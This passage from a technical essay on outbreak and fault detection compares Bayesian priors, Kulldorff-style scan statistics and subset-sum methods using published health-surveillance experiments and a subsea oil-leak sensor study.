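On one such day, 30 January 2005, the total probability of an outbreak was 87%, although nobody had added any cases. The most probable rectangle had only 12%, because many overlapping rectangles shared the rest. This division varies widely from day to day, so the probability of the top rectangle is a poor alarm signal. The total is steadier, and with a learned prior, alarms based on it detected outbreaks slightly faster than Kulldorff's scan even on pharmacy sales, because that prior reflects past errors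 in the expected counts.

Kulldorff's scan also raises too many false alarms. Neill found that its randomisation test, at a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, flagged between 28% and 57% of ordinary days in the cough and cold data. Setting thresholds from past scores, as in these experiments, compensates for this. Correcting the expected counts helps more directly. Multiplying the 28-day average by the ratio of the county's 7-day average to its 28-day average shortened the expectation-based Poisson scan's delays by more than a day.

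A simple rule for responding to alarms can also speed up detection. In *Generalized AMOC Curves For Evaluation and Improvement of Event Surveillance*, Jiang, Cooper and Neill (2009) tested the 2005 scan on simulated influenza. The scan was slow at low false alarm rates, but it improved when they waited for two high scores in a row, since chance spikes seldom last two days.

### Adding neighbourhoods to a county-wide detector

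The most direct test of city-wide and neighbourhood hypotheses starts from PANDA-CDCA, a Bayesian detector that originally had no neighbourhood hypotheses. It models the symptom that each emergency patient reports and computes the probability of 12 kinds of outbreak, including influenza, anthrax and botulism. In the model, an outbreak gives every resident of the county the same increased chance of falling ill. The version in Jiang and Cooper (2007), *A Recursive Algorithm for Spatial Cluster Detection*, starts each day with a 5% probability of an outbreak. It gives influenza 80% of that probability and botulism 1%, so botulism's log prior probability is 4.4 nats lower than influenza's.

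Jiang and Cooper (2010), in *A Bayesian spatio-temporal method for disease outbreak detection*, added two unknowns to the original detector, the affected rectangle and the number of days since the outbreak began. The prior gives equal weight to every rectangle in the 16 by 16 grid and to every possible duration. The model assumes that cases have grown steadily over that time. The original detector analysed each day's data separately, and during a real influenza outbreak, its estimated probability of an outbreak had swung between very high and very low values from one day to the next.

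Jiang and Cooper tested both versions on emergency visits from 2004, about 580 a day from 110 ZIP codes. They added 120 simulated outbreaks of influenza and 120 of cryptosporidiosis, a diarrhoeal disease that often spreads through water. Each outbreak lasted 30 days and stayed within two to six adjacent squares. Case numbers grew at different rates and dropped sharply every second day. They drew the patients' symptoms from distributions that differed from the model's, to avoid favouring the Bayesian detectors.

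The extended version detected outbreaks of both diseases faster at every false alarm rate tested, from 0 to 15 a year. In each comparison, the posterior probability that its average delay was shorter exceeded 0.9999. It also continued to signal an alarm more consistently after detecting an outbreak.

*A Bayesian network model for spatial event surveillance* (Jiang, Neill and Cooper, 2010) reports detection delays for a version of the model that includes neighbourhoods but not growth over time. With no false alarms in a year, this version detected cryptosporidiosis after 3.56 days on average and influenza after 8.11. The outbreaks lasted 30 to 60 days. When the simulated symptoms differed greatly from those in the model, the delays rose only to 4.63 and 10.81 days.

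Cryptosporidiosis has more distinctive symptoms than influenza. Patients with cryptosporidiosis are 600 times as likely as patients with ordinary illnesses to report bloody stools, while the highest such ratio for influenza is 13.5, for a cough. Jiang and Cooper's extended detector was clearly faster than SaTScan, the software for Kulldorff's scan, at detecting cryptosporidiosis, the disease with the more distinctive symptoms. For influenza, SaTScan was faster at five false alarms a year, and there was no clear difference at the other rates. SaTScan's results benefited somewhat from the Bayesian model, however, because the researchers used that model to identify the three most distinctive symptoms and had SaTScan count only those.

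Some of the improvement over the original detector comes from the model of growth over time rather than the neighbourhood hypotheses. *A real-time temporal Bayesian architecture for event surveillance*, by the same two researchers, added only the growth model and shortened delays at low false alarm rates.

The experiment also had no county-wide outbreaks, for which the original detector has the better prior. The whole county is just one of the 18,496 rectangles in the full grid, so a county-wide outbreak has a prior penalty of up to 9.8 nats. A designer could avoid most of this penalty by giving half the prior weight to the whole county and half to the smaller rectangles. The county-wide penalty would then be 0.7 nats, and the penalty for each neighbourhood would rise by only 0.7 nats. The hierarchical prior for the hundred sensors works in the same way.

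### Small outbreaks in New York City

Results were much worse when New York City's health department tested methods for everyday use. In *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*, Mathes, Lall and colleagues (2017) added 120 simulated local outbreaks to two years of respiratory visits from the city's emergency departments. They compared four methods at a specificity of 95%, which allows a false alarm on one day in 20. Kulldorff's spatial scan detected 3% of the outbreaks and a Bayesian regression detected 2%. A mixed regression model and a scan over both space and time detected none. The spatial scan detected only 8% of even the largest outbreaks.

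The small size of the outbreaks explains much of this. On average, they added two visits a day in each of about three ZIP codes, where four a day was normal. Even if visits varied no more than Poisson counts, this would provide only about 1.3 nats of evidence a day across the three ZIP codes. The spatial scan used one day at a time, and singling out one of the city's 183 ZIP codes alone takes 5.2 nats of evidence. By contrast, the slowest emergency-department outbreak in the 2005 experiment added six visits on its sixth day in each affected ZIP code, where about 0.4 was normal. That provides about 12 nats per ZIP code in a single day.

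A scan that combines several days should have had a better chance, but the one in this test found nothing at the chosen specificity. Real visits probably vary more than Poisson counts, and the data contained real outbreaks, which the evaluation counted as false alarms. The Bayesian regression raised alarms for single ZIP codes and, unlike the 2005 Bayesian scan, didn't combine neighbouring ones into a cluster, so its 2% is weak evidence of how well that scan would perform. The regression was also more complex and took ten weeks to program, compared with three days for each scan.

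Local hypotheses did better in a trial using China's national outbreak warning system. Li and Liao compared a version based on time alone with one based on time and place, over a year in 221 counties. Both detected 98% of outbreaks, but the version that included place produced 60% fewer signals and detected outbreaks one day sooner.

### Daily scans of diagnosed cases

New York has run SaTScan every day since 2014 on reports of diagnosed infectious diseases. These reports include far fewer unrelated cases than records of emergency visits for a cough, so a handful of patients can be enough to reveal a cluster. Levin-Rector, Kulldorff and colleagues (2024) note in *Prospective Spatiotemporal Cluster Detection Using SaTScan* that two cases of salmonellosis on the same block on the same day could be of great interest. In 2015 the daily scans gave the first signal of what was then the second-largest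 community outbreak of Legionnaires' disease in the United States. They have also detected outbreaks of salmonellosis, shigellosis and COVID-19.

The city mainly uses a method introduced in *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection* (Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues, 2005). It needs only case data, not population figures. If five census tracts normally have 2.3% of the city's cases of a disease and the city has 100 cases in the current period, the expected count in those tracts is 2.3. The method searches for places and periods with more cases than expected, then shuffles the dates among the cases to estimate how often chance would produce an equally strong cluster.

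The standard settings cover clusters that are still active, have lasted 2 to 30 days and contain up to half of all cases. The department receives an alert if chance alone would produce a cluster that strong no more than once in 100 days. A conventional 5% significance level would give about 18 false alerts a year for each disease.

This scan has no explicit prior, but its settings rule out some hypotheses. For locally acquired Zika, the department limited clusters to a radius of one kilometre, based on how far the mosquitoes fly and how far residents move. Levin-Rector and colleagues warn against repeating an analysis with different maximum sizes, because doing so makes the stated false alarm rate incorrect. A Bayesian scan could include several maximum sizes at once by dividing its prior weight among them.

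The permutation scan takes each day's city-wide total as given, so it raises no alarm if cases rise by the same proportion in every neighbourhood. The city needs separate methods based on time alone to detect such a rise.

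## Outbreaks of irregular shape: priors over subsets of places

Outbreaks can have irregular shapes. Wind can carry anthrax spores in a long plume, for example, and a scan that considers only compact regions has no hypothesis that fits. Giving every subset of places the same weight is no solution either, because each subset of the 97 ZIP codes in Allegheny County, which most of the following experiments cover, would have a negative log prior of 67 nats.

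Daniel Neill and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University looked for something in between. In several experiments, they kept the Bayesian scan's disease model and changed only the prior over affected places, so the differences in detection delay come from that prior.

### A prior in four steps

Shao, Liu and Neill (2011), in *A Generalized Fast Subset Sums Framework for Bayesian Event Detection*, define their prior by a procedure for drawing the affected places at random:

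1. Choose a ZIP code as the centre, with all 97 equally likely.
2. Choose a neighbourhood size k, with every size from 1 to some maximum equally likely.
3. Form the neighbourhood from the centre and its k − 1 nearest neighbours, measuring distances between the midpoints of the ZIP codes.
4. Include each place in the neighbourhood with probability p, independently of the others.

If neighbourhoods can contain up to 97 places, the first two steps add 2 log 97, or 9.1 nats, to the negative log prior, about as much as picking one of the 10,000 rectangles on the grid. The fourth step gives a particular set of s places within the neighbourhood a weight of pˢ(1 − p)ᵏ⁻ˢ. Any subset can be drawn, but scattered ones fit only in a large neighbourhood and so tend to have less weight.

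Suppose an outbreak affects five ZIP codes. If they form a compact cluster, a neighbourhood of five contains them and nothing else. If they lie in a line, the smallest neighbourhood around them might contain 25. The fourth step then adds the following prior costs, in nats:

| Value of p | Compact (5 of 5 places) | Elongated (5 of 25 places) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | impossible |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 17.3 |
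| 0.2 | 8.0 | 12.5 |

(Larger neighbourhoods also contain the same five places. Counting them lowers the costs by about 0.7 nats for p = 0.5 and 1.6 nats for p = 0.2.)

Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the log prior probability of the elongated outbreak by nearly five nats and lowers that of the compact one by about as much. The prior is hierarchical because the centre and neighbourhood size are unknown and the monitor infers them from the data. A few suspicious ZIP codes therefore make nearby ones more suspect. The parameter p is fixed unless the designer gives it its own prior.

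### From 2ᵏ subsets to k factors

A neighbourhood of 30 places has about a billion subsets, too many to check individually for every centre and size. The independence in the fourth step makes these checks unnecessary, by the same algebra that simplified the separate prior for many streams.

Take a neighbourhood of three places, A, B and C, with likelihood ratios of 10, 0.1 and 4. The data suggest an outbreak in A and C but not in B, which lies between them. Under the model, the likelihood ratio of a set of places is the product of their individual ratios, and the empty set has a ratio of 1. With p = 0.5, each of the eight subsets has a weight of 1/8, so the average is

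(1 + 10 + 0.1 + 4 + 1 + 40 + 0.4 + 4) / 8 = 7.56.

The terms stand for the empty set, A, B, C, AB, AC, BC and ABC. Each place contributes either a factor of 1 − p, if the subset leaves it out, or p times its likelihood ratio, if the subset includes it. Adding up all combinations of these choices is the same as multiplying out

(0.5 + 0.5 × 10) × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) × (0.5 + 0.5 × 4) = 5.5 × 0.55 × 2.5 = 7.56.

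For any p, the factor for each place has the same form as it did for a stream:

**(1 − p) + p × LR**

where LR is the likelihood ratio of one place. This holds for a given centre, neighbourhood size, outbreak severity and duration. The monitor repeats the calculation for all combinations of these and averages the results.

The choice of p also affects how much each place's evidence counts. With p = 1, a place that looks healthy can lower the product without limit. With p = 0.5 it can lower the product's logarithm by at most 0.69 nats, and with p = 0.2 by at most 0.22. But a place with strong evidence of an outbreak also adds less than it would with p = 1, by up to 0.69 nats for p = 0.5 and up to 1.6 for p = 0.2. In the example, p = 1 gives 10 × 0.1 × 4 = 4 for the whole neighbourhood, about half as much as p = 0.5, because B counts fully against it.

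The same factors give the probability that each place is affected. If there is an outbreak in this neighbourhood, that probability is p × LR / [(1 − p) + p × LR]. With p = 0.5, it is 91% for A, 9% for B and 80% for C. The monitor can therefore map the outbreak without computing the probability of any particular subset.

### Circles compared with all subsets

Two earlier methods are special cases of this prior. With p = 1, every place in the neighbourhood is affected, so the hypotheses are circular regions, as in an earlier version of the Bayesian scan. With p = 0.5, all 2ᵏ subsets of a neighbourhood are equally likely and each factor becomes (1 + LR)/2. This case is Fast Subset Sums, which Neill (2011) introduced in *Fast Bayesian scan statistics for multivariate event detection and visualization*.

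Neill compared the two on two years of emergency visits for coughs and nausea, with averages of 44 and 26 visits a day in the whole county. He chose ten regions of different shapes and added 200 simulated outbreaks to each. The outbreaks lasted 14 days and grew steadily. Both methods were allowed one false alarm a month, and a missed outbreak counted as 14 days. The table gives average days to detection for some of the regions, with the share of outbreaks detected in brackets:

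| Region | Circles (p = 1) | Fast Subset Sums (p = 0.5) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Compact, downtown Pittsburgh | 8.3 (96%) | 7.6 (98%) |
| Compact, west of Pittsburgh | 4.2 (100%) | 4.0 (100%) |
| Two separate clusters | 10.3 (72%) | 9.1 (85%) |
| Highly elongated, downtown | 10.4 (69%) | 8.3 (95%) |
| Highly elongated, north of the county | 7.4 (99%) | 5.9 (100%) |
| Average of all ten regions | 8.0 (91%) | 7.0 (97%) |

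In these runs both methods considered outbreaks that had begun up to three days earlier. When Neill extended this to seven days, the circular method was faster for two of the three compact regions, but by no more than 0.14 days. Fast Subset Sums was still 2.2 days faster for the highly elongated outbreak downtown. Adding irregular shapes to the prior thus sped up detection of the elongated outbreak far more than it slowed detection of the compact ones.

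Fast Subset Sums did better even on compact outbreaks in the three-day runs, which is surprising because the circular prior gives these outbreaks more weight. A likely reason is that the added cases were few and unevenly spread. Many ZIP codes have no cough patients on a given day, so even a circular outbreak looks patchy in the data.

Fast Subset Sums took under nine seconds for each day of data, about 7.5 times as long as the search over circles. Neill estimated that checking the subsets one by one would take 2 × 10¹⁷ years for a single day of data.

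### Different values of p

Neill suggested that p could also lie between 0.5 and 1, which would favour compact outbreaks while still allowing irregular ones. Shao and colleagues tried ten values from 0.1 to 1, and the largest reported gain came from lowering p below 0.5. With one false alarm a month, p = 0.2 detected elongated outbreaks nearly a day sooner than p = 0.5. The fastest value for compact outbreaks was p = 0.5. These results fit the prior penalties in the example with five ZIP codes, except that p = 1 performed poorly on compact outbreaks.

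Their main experiment used outbreaks drawn from the prior itself, with p set to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Each outbreak lasted ten days, and a missed outbreak counted as taking ten days to detect. They compared circles, Fast Subset Sums, a prior that gives equal weight to all ten values of p, and a prior whose weights were learned from 100 earlier outbreaks of the same type. The two methods with a fixed p did well when the true value was close to the assumed one and were slower when it wasn't. For small true values, the learned prior was substantially faster than the other three methods.

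A health department may face several kinds of outbreak, however, so the more telling test is one in which half of the outbreaks had p = 0.2 and half had p = 0.8. The average delays in days were:

| Data | Circles | p = 0.5 | Equal weights on ten values | Learned weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cough | 6.16 | 5.36 | 5.51 | 5.51 |
| Nausea | 4.00 | 3.67 | 3.59 | 3.61 |

Shao and colleagues comment that learning p was slightly better overall than fixing p = 0.5 or using equal weights. The cough delays don't support this, since p = 0.5 was the fastest and learning p was no faster than equal weights. In the nausea data, learning p was marginally slower than equal weights. With 100 test outbreaks in each data set, these small differences may well be due to chance. The only clear result is that circles were the slowest.

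Learning did help locate the outbreak, but equal weights again did as well. In the cough data on day seven, the overlap between the true and detected areas (the number of ZIP codes in both divided by the number in either) was 0.64 for both the learned prior and equal weights, 0.59 for p = 0.5, and 0.48 for circles.

The similar delays are unsurprising for outbreaks of mixed type. Averaging over ten values of p with equal weights lowers the log Bayes factor by at most log 10, or 2.3 nats, compared with the best single value. A learned prior that splits its weight equally between 0.2 and 0.8, the only values that occur, still lowers it by up to 0.7 nats. Learning can therefore raise the log Bayes factor by about 1.6 nats, and an outbreak that grows every day soon adds that much evidence.

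The saving can be larger for outbreaks with a single small p, where it can include the full 2.3 nats. The alarm threshold may also differ, because Shao and colleagues set each threshold from the scores on ordinary days, and a prior that includes large values of p also picks up compact clusters that occur by chance on those days.

### Learning p from past outbreaks

The learned prior requires labelled outbreaks, meaning past outbreaks for which somebody has recorded the affected ZIP codes. The records don't include the centre, the neighbourhood size or p, so the method works with probabilities:

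1. For each candidate value of p, it calculates how likely the recorded set of places would be, averaging over all centres and neighbourhood sizes. Neighbourhoods that don't contain the whole set contribute nothing.
2. It rescales these ten likelihoods to add up to 1. This gives a probability for each value of p in that outbreak.
3. It averages the probabilities over all past outbreaks, together with one imaginary outbreak for which all ten values are equally probable.

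The imaginary outbreak keeps every value of p possible, which protects the monitor if the next outbreak is of a new type.

In the earlier example of five ZIP codes in a line, suppose we count only neighbourhoods around the centre for which 25 places are enough to cover all five. The second step then assigns a probability of 48% to p = 0.2, 32% to p = 0.1, 17% to p = 0.3 and about 3% to all other values, including 0.2% to p = 0.5. One outbreak is this informative because it shows whether each of some 25 places was affected.

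This helps to explain why the method needs few examples. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25, 50 and 200 training outbreaks instead of 100 and found no significant differences in detection. Using 100 candidate values of p instead of ten took ten times as long and didn't improve detection.

The current outbreak is a poor source of information about p by comparison, because the monitor has to infer from noisy counts which places are affected. In one test, Shao and colleagues gave the monitor two outbreak types that differed only in p, 0.2 for one and 0.8 for the other. At the start of an outbreak, it divided the probability almost evenly between them. When the outbreak ended ten days later, the correct type had an average probability of only 76% in the cough data and 79% in the nausea data. An alarm usually has to come well before that, so a monitor without records of past outbreaks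 will learn p too late to be of much use.

A further test used outbreaks that were not drawn from the prior. Each began in a random ZIP code and spread to more of its nearest neighbours every day, with more cases near the centre. After training on 100 of these outbreaks, the method with the learned prior was not significantly slower than the fastest method at detecting another 100. This suggests that the learned prior can handle growth over time and uneven severity, but it is weaker evidence about irregular shapes because these outbreaks covered circular areas.

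All the labelled outbreaks were simulated, and those used for training resembled those used for testing. Real records are scarce, and a department with only a handful could use equal weights on p, which did as well as learned weights in the mixed outbreaks.

### Learning the centre and the radius

Learning more about where outbreaks occur doesn't always help. Makatchev and Neill (2008), in *Learning Outbreak Regions in Bayesian Spatial Scan Statistics*, used a prior in which the probability that an outbreak affects a place falls with the distance d from an unknown centre:

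probability = 1 / (1 + e^((d − r)/h))

At distance r the probability is one half, and h determines how blurred the edge is. Makatchev and Neill estimated r and h from 50 simulated outbreaks, and also estimated a separate weight for each of the 97 possible centres. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the centre and radius of each outbreak and updating the prior to fit those estimates. They then compared the learned prior with one that gives all regions equal weight, using 1,000 new outbreaks in the respiratory visits of 2002.

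They tried three assumptions about the radius: a single value for all outbreaks, a uniform distribution between two learned limits, and a normal distribution with a learned mean. With at most four false alarms a year, the uniform and normal versions tended to beat the prior without learning by a large margin. When more false alarms were allowed, the differences were small.

Simpler priors did as well or better in several cases:

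- The single radius often did worse than no learning at all. It is the narrowest of the three assumptions, and an estimate from 50 outbreaks can be well off.
- When the true radii followed a normal distribution, the normal version should have had the advantage. The uniform version still did better, because it depends less on an accurate estimate of the mean.
- When outbreaks clustered around downtown Pittsburgh, learning the weights of the centres brought essentially no benefit over treating all centres alike. Fifty outbreaks are too few to estimate 96 free weights.
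- When each outbreak had two centres, which the prior doesn't allow for, learning helped at up to four false alarms a year. Above that it made no difference or slowed detection slightly.

The weights of the centres are much harder to learn than p, because each outbreak has only one centre, whereas every place in every outbreak, affected or not, gives information about p. It therefore makes sense to learn the few parameters that all outbreaks share and to treat all centres as equally likely, unless there are far more records or a definite reason to expect outbreaks in a particular place.

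### Searching for the best subset

Neill (2012), in *Fast subset scan for spatial pattern detection*, returned to Kulldorff's approach of looking for the single highest-scoring region, but without restricting its shape. With C cases where B were expected, a set of places has the score

C log(C/B) + B − C

if C is larger than B, and zero otherwise. Neill proved that the best set can be found without trying them all. The monitor ranks the places by the ratio of actual to expected cases. It then only has to compare the top place, the top two, the top three and so on. If the best set contained a place with a low ratio but left out one with a higher ratio, then dropping the low one or adding the high one would give a score at least as good.

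Suppose three places each expect two cases and record six, five and one. The first place alone scores 2.6, the first two score 4.1, and all three score 2.3. The best set is the first two places, and finding it took three calculations instead of seven. For 97 ZIP codes, a search takes about 0.04 seconds for each day of data.

Neill tested the search on 2,000 simulated respiratory outbreaks in ten regions, with one false alarm a month:

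| Search | Average days to detection |
|---|---:|
| Circles | 9.43 |
| All subsets of the county | 10.25 |
| Subsets of a centre and its nine nearest neighbours | 7.60 |
| Subsets within a fixed radius | 7.64 |
| All subsets, with a penalty for each place in the neighbourhood | 7.54 |

An unrestricted search over all subsets detected outbreaks more slowly than a search over circles and missed 29% of them, compared with 21%. Equal weights on all subsets would lead one to expect this, because on an ordinary day some scattered set of ZIP codes has unusually many patients, and the threshold has to be high enough that this set doesn't raise an alarm. Neill points out that such a search also favours sets containing about half of all places, as equal weights did with the hundred sensors.

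Restricting the search to nearby places cut the delay by almost two days compared with circles, the gain reported in the paper's summary. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because Neill tried 12 settings for each method and the table gives the one that did best on the test outbreaks themselves. Still, the advantage doesn't depend on one particular setting, since neighbourhoods of 5 to 45 places all beat circles, although larger ones didn't.

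The penalty in the last row works like a prior, because subtracting L nats for each place in the neighbourhood is equivalent to multiplying the neighbourhood's prior weight by e^(−L) per place. Fast Subset Sums divides the weight of a neighbourhood among 2ᵏ subsets, which lowers each subset's log weight by log 2, or 0.69 nats, for each place in the neighbourhood. The best value of L in Neill's experiment was 0.8, which is nearly the same penalty.

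*Penalized Fast Subset Scanning* (Speakman, Somanchi and colleagues, 2016) lets the designer give each place its own probability pᵢ of being affected, and adds log[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)] to the score of any set that includes that place. The highest-scoring set is then the most probable one, and finding it requires checking at most two sets per place.

In their example, places near the centre get a bonus and places near the edge of the neighbourhood a penalty. At the weaker of the two main settings, the probability falls from 73% at the centre to 27% at the edge. The adjusted search detected a similar share of simulated outbreaks over a wide range of neighbourhood sizes, while the unadjusted search did poorly if the size was badly chosen. The adjusted search also detected more simulated anthrax attacks than the unadjusted search or a search over circles when only half of the patients went to hospitals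 that reported their data. Speakman and colleagues measured the share of attacks detected on one fixed day, so the test doesn't show how many days the adjustment saves.

### The best subset and the sum over subsets

Fast Subset Sums adds up the evidence for all subsets, while the fast subset scan keeps only the best one. In the example with places A, B and C, the best subset is AC, which contributes 5 to a total of 7.56. Ignoring the other seven subsets lowers the log of the total by only 0.4 nats.

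The gap between the sum over subsets and the best single subset is much wider for a faint outbreak in many places. Suppose a neighbourhood has 20 places, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and p = 0.5. The sum over subsets is 1.25²⁰, or about 87, which is 4.5 nats in favour of an outbreak. The best subset contains all 20 places, but its weighted likelihood ratio is only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.003, which is 5.8 nats against an outbreak. This is because no single subset stands out, even though nearly all of them fit somewhat better than "nothing is wrong".

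Some of this difference disappears in practice because each method has its own threshold, and on ordinary days the best subset's weighted score is even lower. In Fellouris and Sokolov's simulation with five sensors, averaging and maximising gave almost the same delays once each had a suitable threshold.

Using a single threshold for many hypotheses of different sizes causes a problem when maximising over them, but a much smaller one when summing. *Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio* (Chan and Walther, 2011) analyses a simpler search, for a raised segment of unknown length and position in a row of n noisy readings. There are n separate segments of length one but only ten that each cover a tenth of the data, so the highest score on healthy data almost always comes from a very short segment. This score sets the threshold for all lengths.

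The signal then has to supply about log n nats of evidence whatever its length, or 9.2 nats for 10,000 readings. The best possible test needs that much for a single raised reading, but only about 2.3 nats, plus a margin for reliability, for a segment covering a tenth of the data. Averaging does well on long segments because a long signal raises the likelihood ratios of many overlapping segments at once. For very short signals, the average in theory needs twice as much evidence as the best test, because it spreads its weight over roughly n² segments. In simulations with 10,000 readings, this loss was small.

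Chan and Walther fix both weaknesses by changing the weights. Long segments that differ by only a few readings are nearly the same hypothesis, so the average can leave most of them out. This reduces the number of segments from about n² to not much more than n and makes the average optimal for every length. For the maximum, they subtract a larger penalty for shorter segments, so that chance peaks in single readings no longer set the threshold for long signals.

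## An undersea oil and gas plant: priors taken from failure rates

Nearly all the priors so far gave every sensor, stream or ZIP code the same probability of being at fault. One attempt to learn which outbreak centres were more likely did not help, because 50 outbreaks were too few. Industrial engineers often know more, because they have long recorded how often valves and connectors fail. A monitor can turn these failure rates into prior weights, so that it needs the least evidence to flag the components that fail most often.

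### Moving weight between components

In the earlier example of a hundred sensors with exactly one fault, a monitor that weights the sensors equally detects a bias of 1 after 23 steps. Suppose the designer distrusts sensor 37 and raises its weight from 1/100 to 1/10. The evidence needed to detect a fault in that sensor falls by log 10, or 2.3 nats. Evidence accumulates at half a nat per step, so the monitor detects the fault about 5 steps sooner. Lowering the weight to 1/10,000 instead raises the evidence needed by log 100, or 4.6 nats, and delays detection by about 9 steps.

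| Weight of sensor 37 | Delay if sensor 37 fails | Delay if another sensor fails |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1/2 | 15 | 24 |
| 1/10 | 18 | 23 |
| 1/100 | 23 | 23 |
| 1/10,000 | 32 | 23 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 41 | 23 |
| 0 | no detection | 23 |

Raising the prior on one sensor barely slows the detection of faults in the others. If sensor 37 has a tenth of the weight, the other 99 share the remaining nine tenths, and each needs only 0.1 nats more evidence, which takes a fifth of a step. Acting on a mistaken hunch about one sensor therefore causes less delay than dismissing a sensor that then fails.

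Averaged over all faults, though, the benefit is small. If sensor 37 really causes a tenth of all faults, the correct weights save 0.14 nats per fault compared with equal weights, or less than a third of a step. The average saving is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true fault frequencies and equal weights, which is large only if a few components cause most of the faults.

### Listening for oil leaks

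The Goliat platform in the Norwegian Barents Sea draws oil through seabed structures called templates. Each template has a manifold, which merges the flow from several wells, and three underwater microphones to detect leaks. *Bayesian Fault Detection and Localization Through Wireless Sensor Networks in Industrial Plants* (Tabella, Ciuonzo and colleagues, 2024) simulates a monitor for one template. The monitor covers 20 components, listed as 14 valves and 6 connectors in *Wireless Sensor Networks for Detection and Localization of Subsea Oil Leakages* (Tabella, Paltrinieri and colleagues, 2021).

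In the model, a leak adds random sound, which makes the readings fluctuate more without shifting their average. The effect weakens with distance from the leak. Every 15 minutes, each sensor squares its reading and compares the result with a threshold. It then transmits a single bit, "leak" or "no leak", to save battery power.

The prior comes from a handbook of offshore failure data, which gives an average of 0.0073 failures a year for a valve and 0.00096 for a connector. Each component fails at random at its own constant rate λ. Because leaks are rare, the model allows only one at a time, and the probability that a given leak comes from component m is approximately

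**weight of m = λₘ / (sum of λ over all components).**

The handbook rates give a prior of 6.8% for each valve and 0.9% for each connector. Detecting a leaking connector therefore takes 2.0 nats more evidence than detecting a leaking valve.

The monitor also treats the failure rates as uncertain. It gives each rate a Gamma prior with the handbook's mean and variance, and updates it whenever an inspection confirms a failure. The prior for a connector is equivalent to observing about 0.37 failures in 389 years of operation. If a connector fails after five years, its estimated rate becomes 1.37 failures in 394 years, 3.6 times the old value, and the log prior probability of a connector fault rises by about 1.3 nats.

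This learning is slow because the whole template should leak only about once in nine years, and a component that hasn't failed keeps its handbook rate however long it has run. A component's failures also change only its own rate. With a fully hierarchical prior, one failed valve would raise the estimated failure rates of the other 13, which might come from the same faulty batch.

### Two ways to combine the reports

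Tabella and colleagues compare two architectures. In the three-layer version, a fusion centre on the seabed combines the three bits from each reading into one, and a second centre accumulates these bits over time. In the two-layer version, a single centre combines all the sensors' bits over space and time in one step.

Both versions run Shiryaev's rule separately for each component, and assume that the chance of failure at each reading is 1 in 4.8 million for a valve and 1 in 37 million for a connector. The alarm sounds when the probabilities that each of the 20 components has failed add up to more than a threshold, and the monitor identifies the component most likely to have failed as the source.

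The two comparison methods adapt standard control charts. The Shewhart chart uses only the current reading and averages the likelihood ratios of the 20 components using the failure-rate weights. The CUSUM chart keeps a running total for each component and sounds the alarm when the largest total crosses a threshold. It gives all components equal weight when combining the sensors' bits.

### Delays and locations in the simulation

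For each alarm threshold, Tabella and colleagues ran 200 simulations, each covering 15 years of operation. They set the leak's strength, measured one metre away, to be equal to that of the background noise, about three times as strong, or ten times as strong (0, 5 and 10 decibels).

At a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 healthy readings, the two-layer version detected leaks with the shortest average delay. It was about 10% faster than CUSUM for the loudest leaks and about 30% faster for the faintest. The three-layer version performed about as well as the Shewhart chart and, for faint leaks, slightly better than CUSUM.

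The Shewhart chart could not reduce false alarms below one reading in 100 because it has no memory, so the most evidence it can require is a simultaneous "leak" report from all three sensors. At the 10-decibel setting in the 2021 study, each sensor gave a false "leak" in 22% to 25% of healthy readings, so all three did so together in about 1.3% of them. The three-layer version can require more evidence because it waits for repeated reports.

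The two-layer version also located leaks most accurately, with CUSUM second. Stricter alarm thresholds made both more accurate, because the monitor had gathered more readings by the time it sounded the alarm. The three-layer version's location error hardly changed with the threshold. Its second centre doesn't receive information about which sensors reported a leak, so it has little evidence about location. Its answer therefore comes almost entirely from the prior, and it tends to pick the component with the highest estimated failure rate.

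Even one false alarm in 1,000 readings means one every ten days, or more than 300 for every real leak. An operator would send an underwater vehicle to inspect the template after each alarm, and so would probably choose a much stricter threshold.

### How much the failure rates contributed

The failure rates can explain only a small part of the 10% to 30% gain. Compared with equal weights of 1/20, the failure-rate weights reduce the evidence needed to detect a leak by 0.3 nats for a valve and increase it by 1.7 nats for a connector. Valves cause about 95% of leaks, so the average reduction is 0.19 nats. A limit of one false alarm in 1,000 readings requires about 6.9 nats of evidence, and not knowing which of the 20 components is leaking adds at most 3.0. The failure-rate weights therefore reduce the total evidence needed by about 2%.

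The Bayesian monitor also adds up the evidence over components and possible start times, while CUSUM keeps only the best-fitting combination. The study measures average delay for leaks that mostly begin after years of healthy operation, and in Halme and Koivunen's earlier simulations, Shiryaev's rule often beat CUSUM on late faults. These differences probably account for most of the gain.

The simulation also gives the Bayesian monitor an advantage, because the true failure rates came from the same Gamma distributions as its prior. On a real template, a valve that handles sand or corrosive fluid may have a far higher failure rate than the one in the handbook. The effect would still be modest, since the monitor needs 2.3 more nats of evidence to make up for a weight that is ten times too low.

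A monitor could be slow to detect connector leaks without much effect on the average delay, because at the handbook rates only about 17 of the roughly 320 leaks in 200 runs of 15 years come from connectors. Based on the detection rates in the 2021 study, the three sensors together supply roughly 0.12 nats of evidence per reading for a leak at 10 decibels. At that rate, the extra 2.0 nats needed to detect a connector leak take about 17 readings, or four hours.

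Failure rates are also not always the best weights for speed. If component m causes a fraction πₘ of leaks and supplies Dₘ nats per reading, the average delay due to the prior is the sum of πₘ × (−log weight) / Dₘ. Minimising this sum gives weights proportional to

πₘ / Dₘ.

A component far from the microphones, with a quarter of the usual evidence rate, should therefore get four times the weight that its failure rate alone would give it. An operator who considers some leaks more harmful can multiply πₘ by the harm each hour of delay would cause. The Bayes factor's limit on false alarms holds for any fixed weights, but with these weights the monitor's output would no longer be the probability of a leak.

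### Low weights and zero weights

A low prior weight only scales down the true fault's term in the Bayes factor by a fixed factor, so it delays the alarm by a bounded amount. If the weight is zero, the term stays at zero however strong the evidence becomes, so Tartakovsky requires a positive weight for every set of streams that the monitor is supposed to cover.

Whether the monitor can still detect an excluded fault depends on the remaining hypotheses. Wu and Yang (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection with Mismatched Post-Change Models*, analyse a CUSUM designed for the wrong fault. In the limit of rare false alarms, its average delay is at most about

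log(1/α) / [D(true fault‖healthy) − D(true fault‖assumed fault)],

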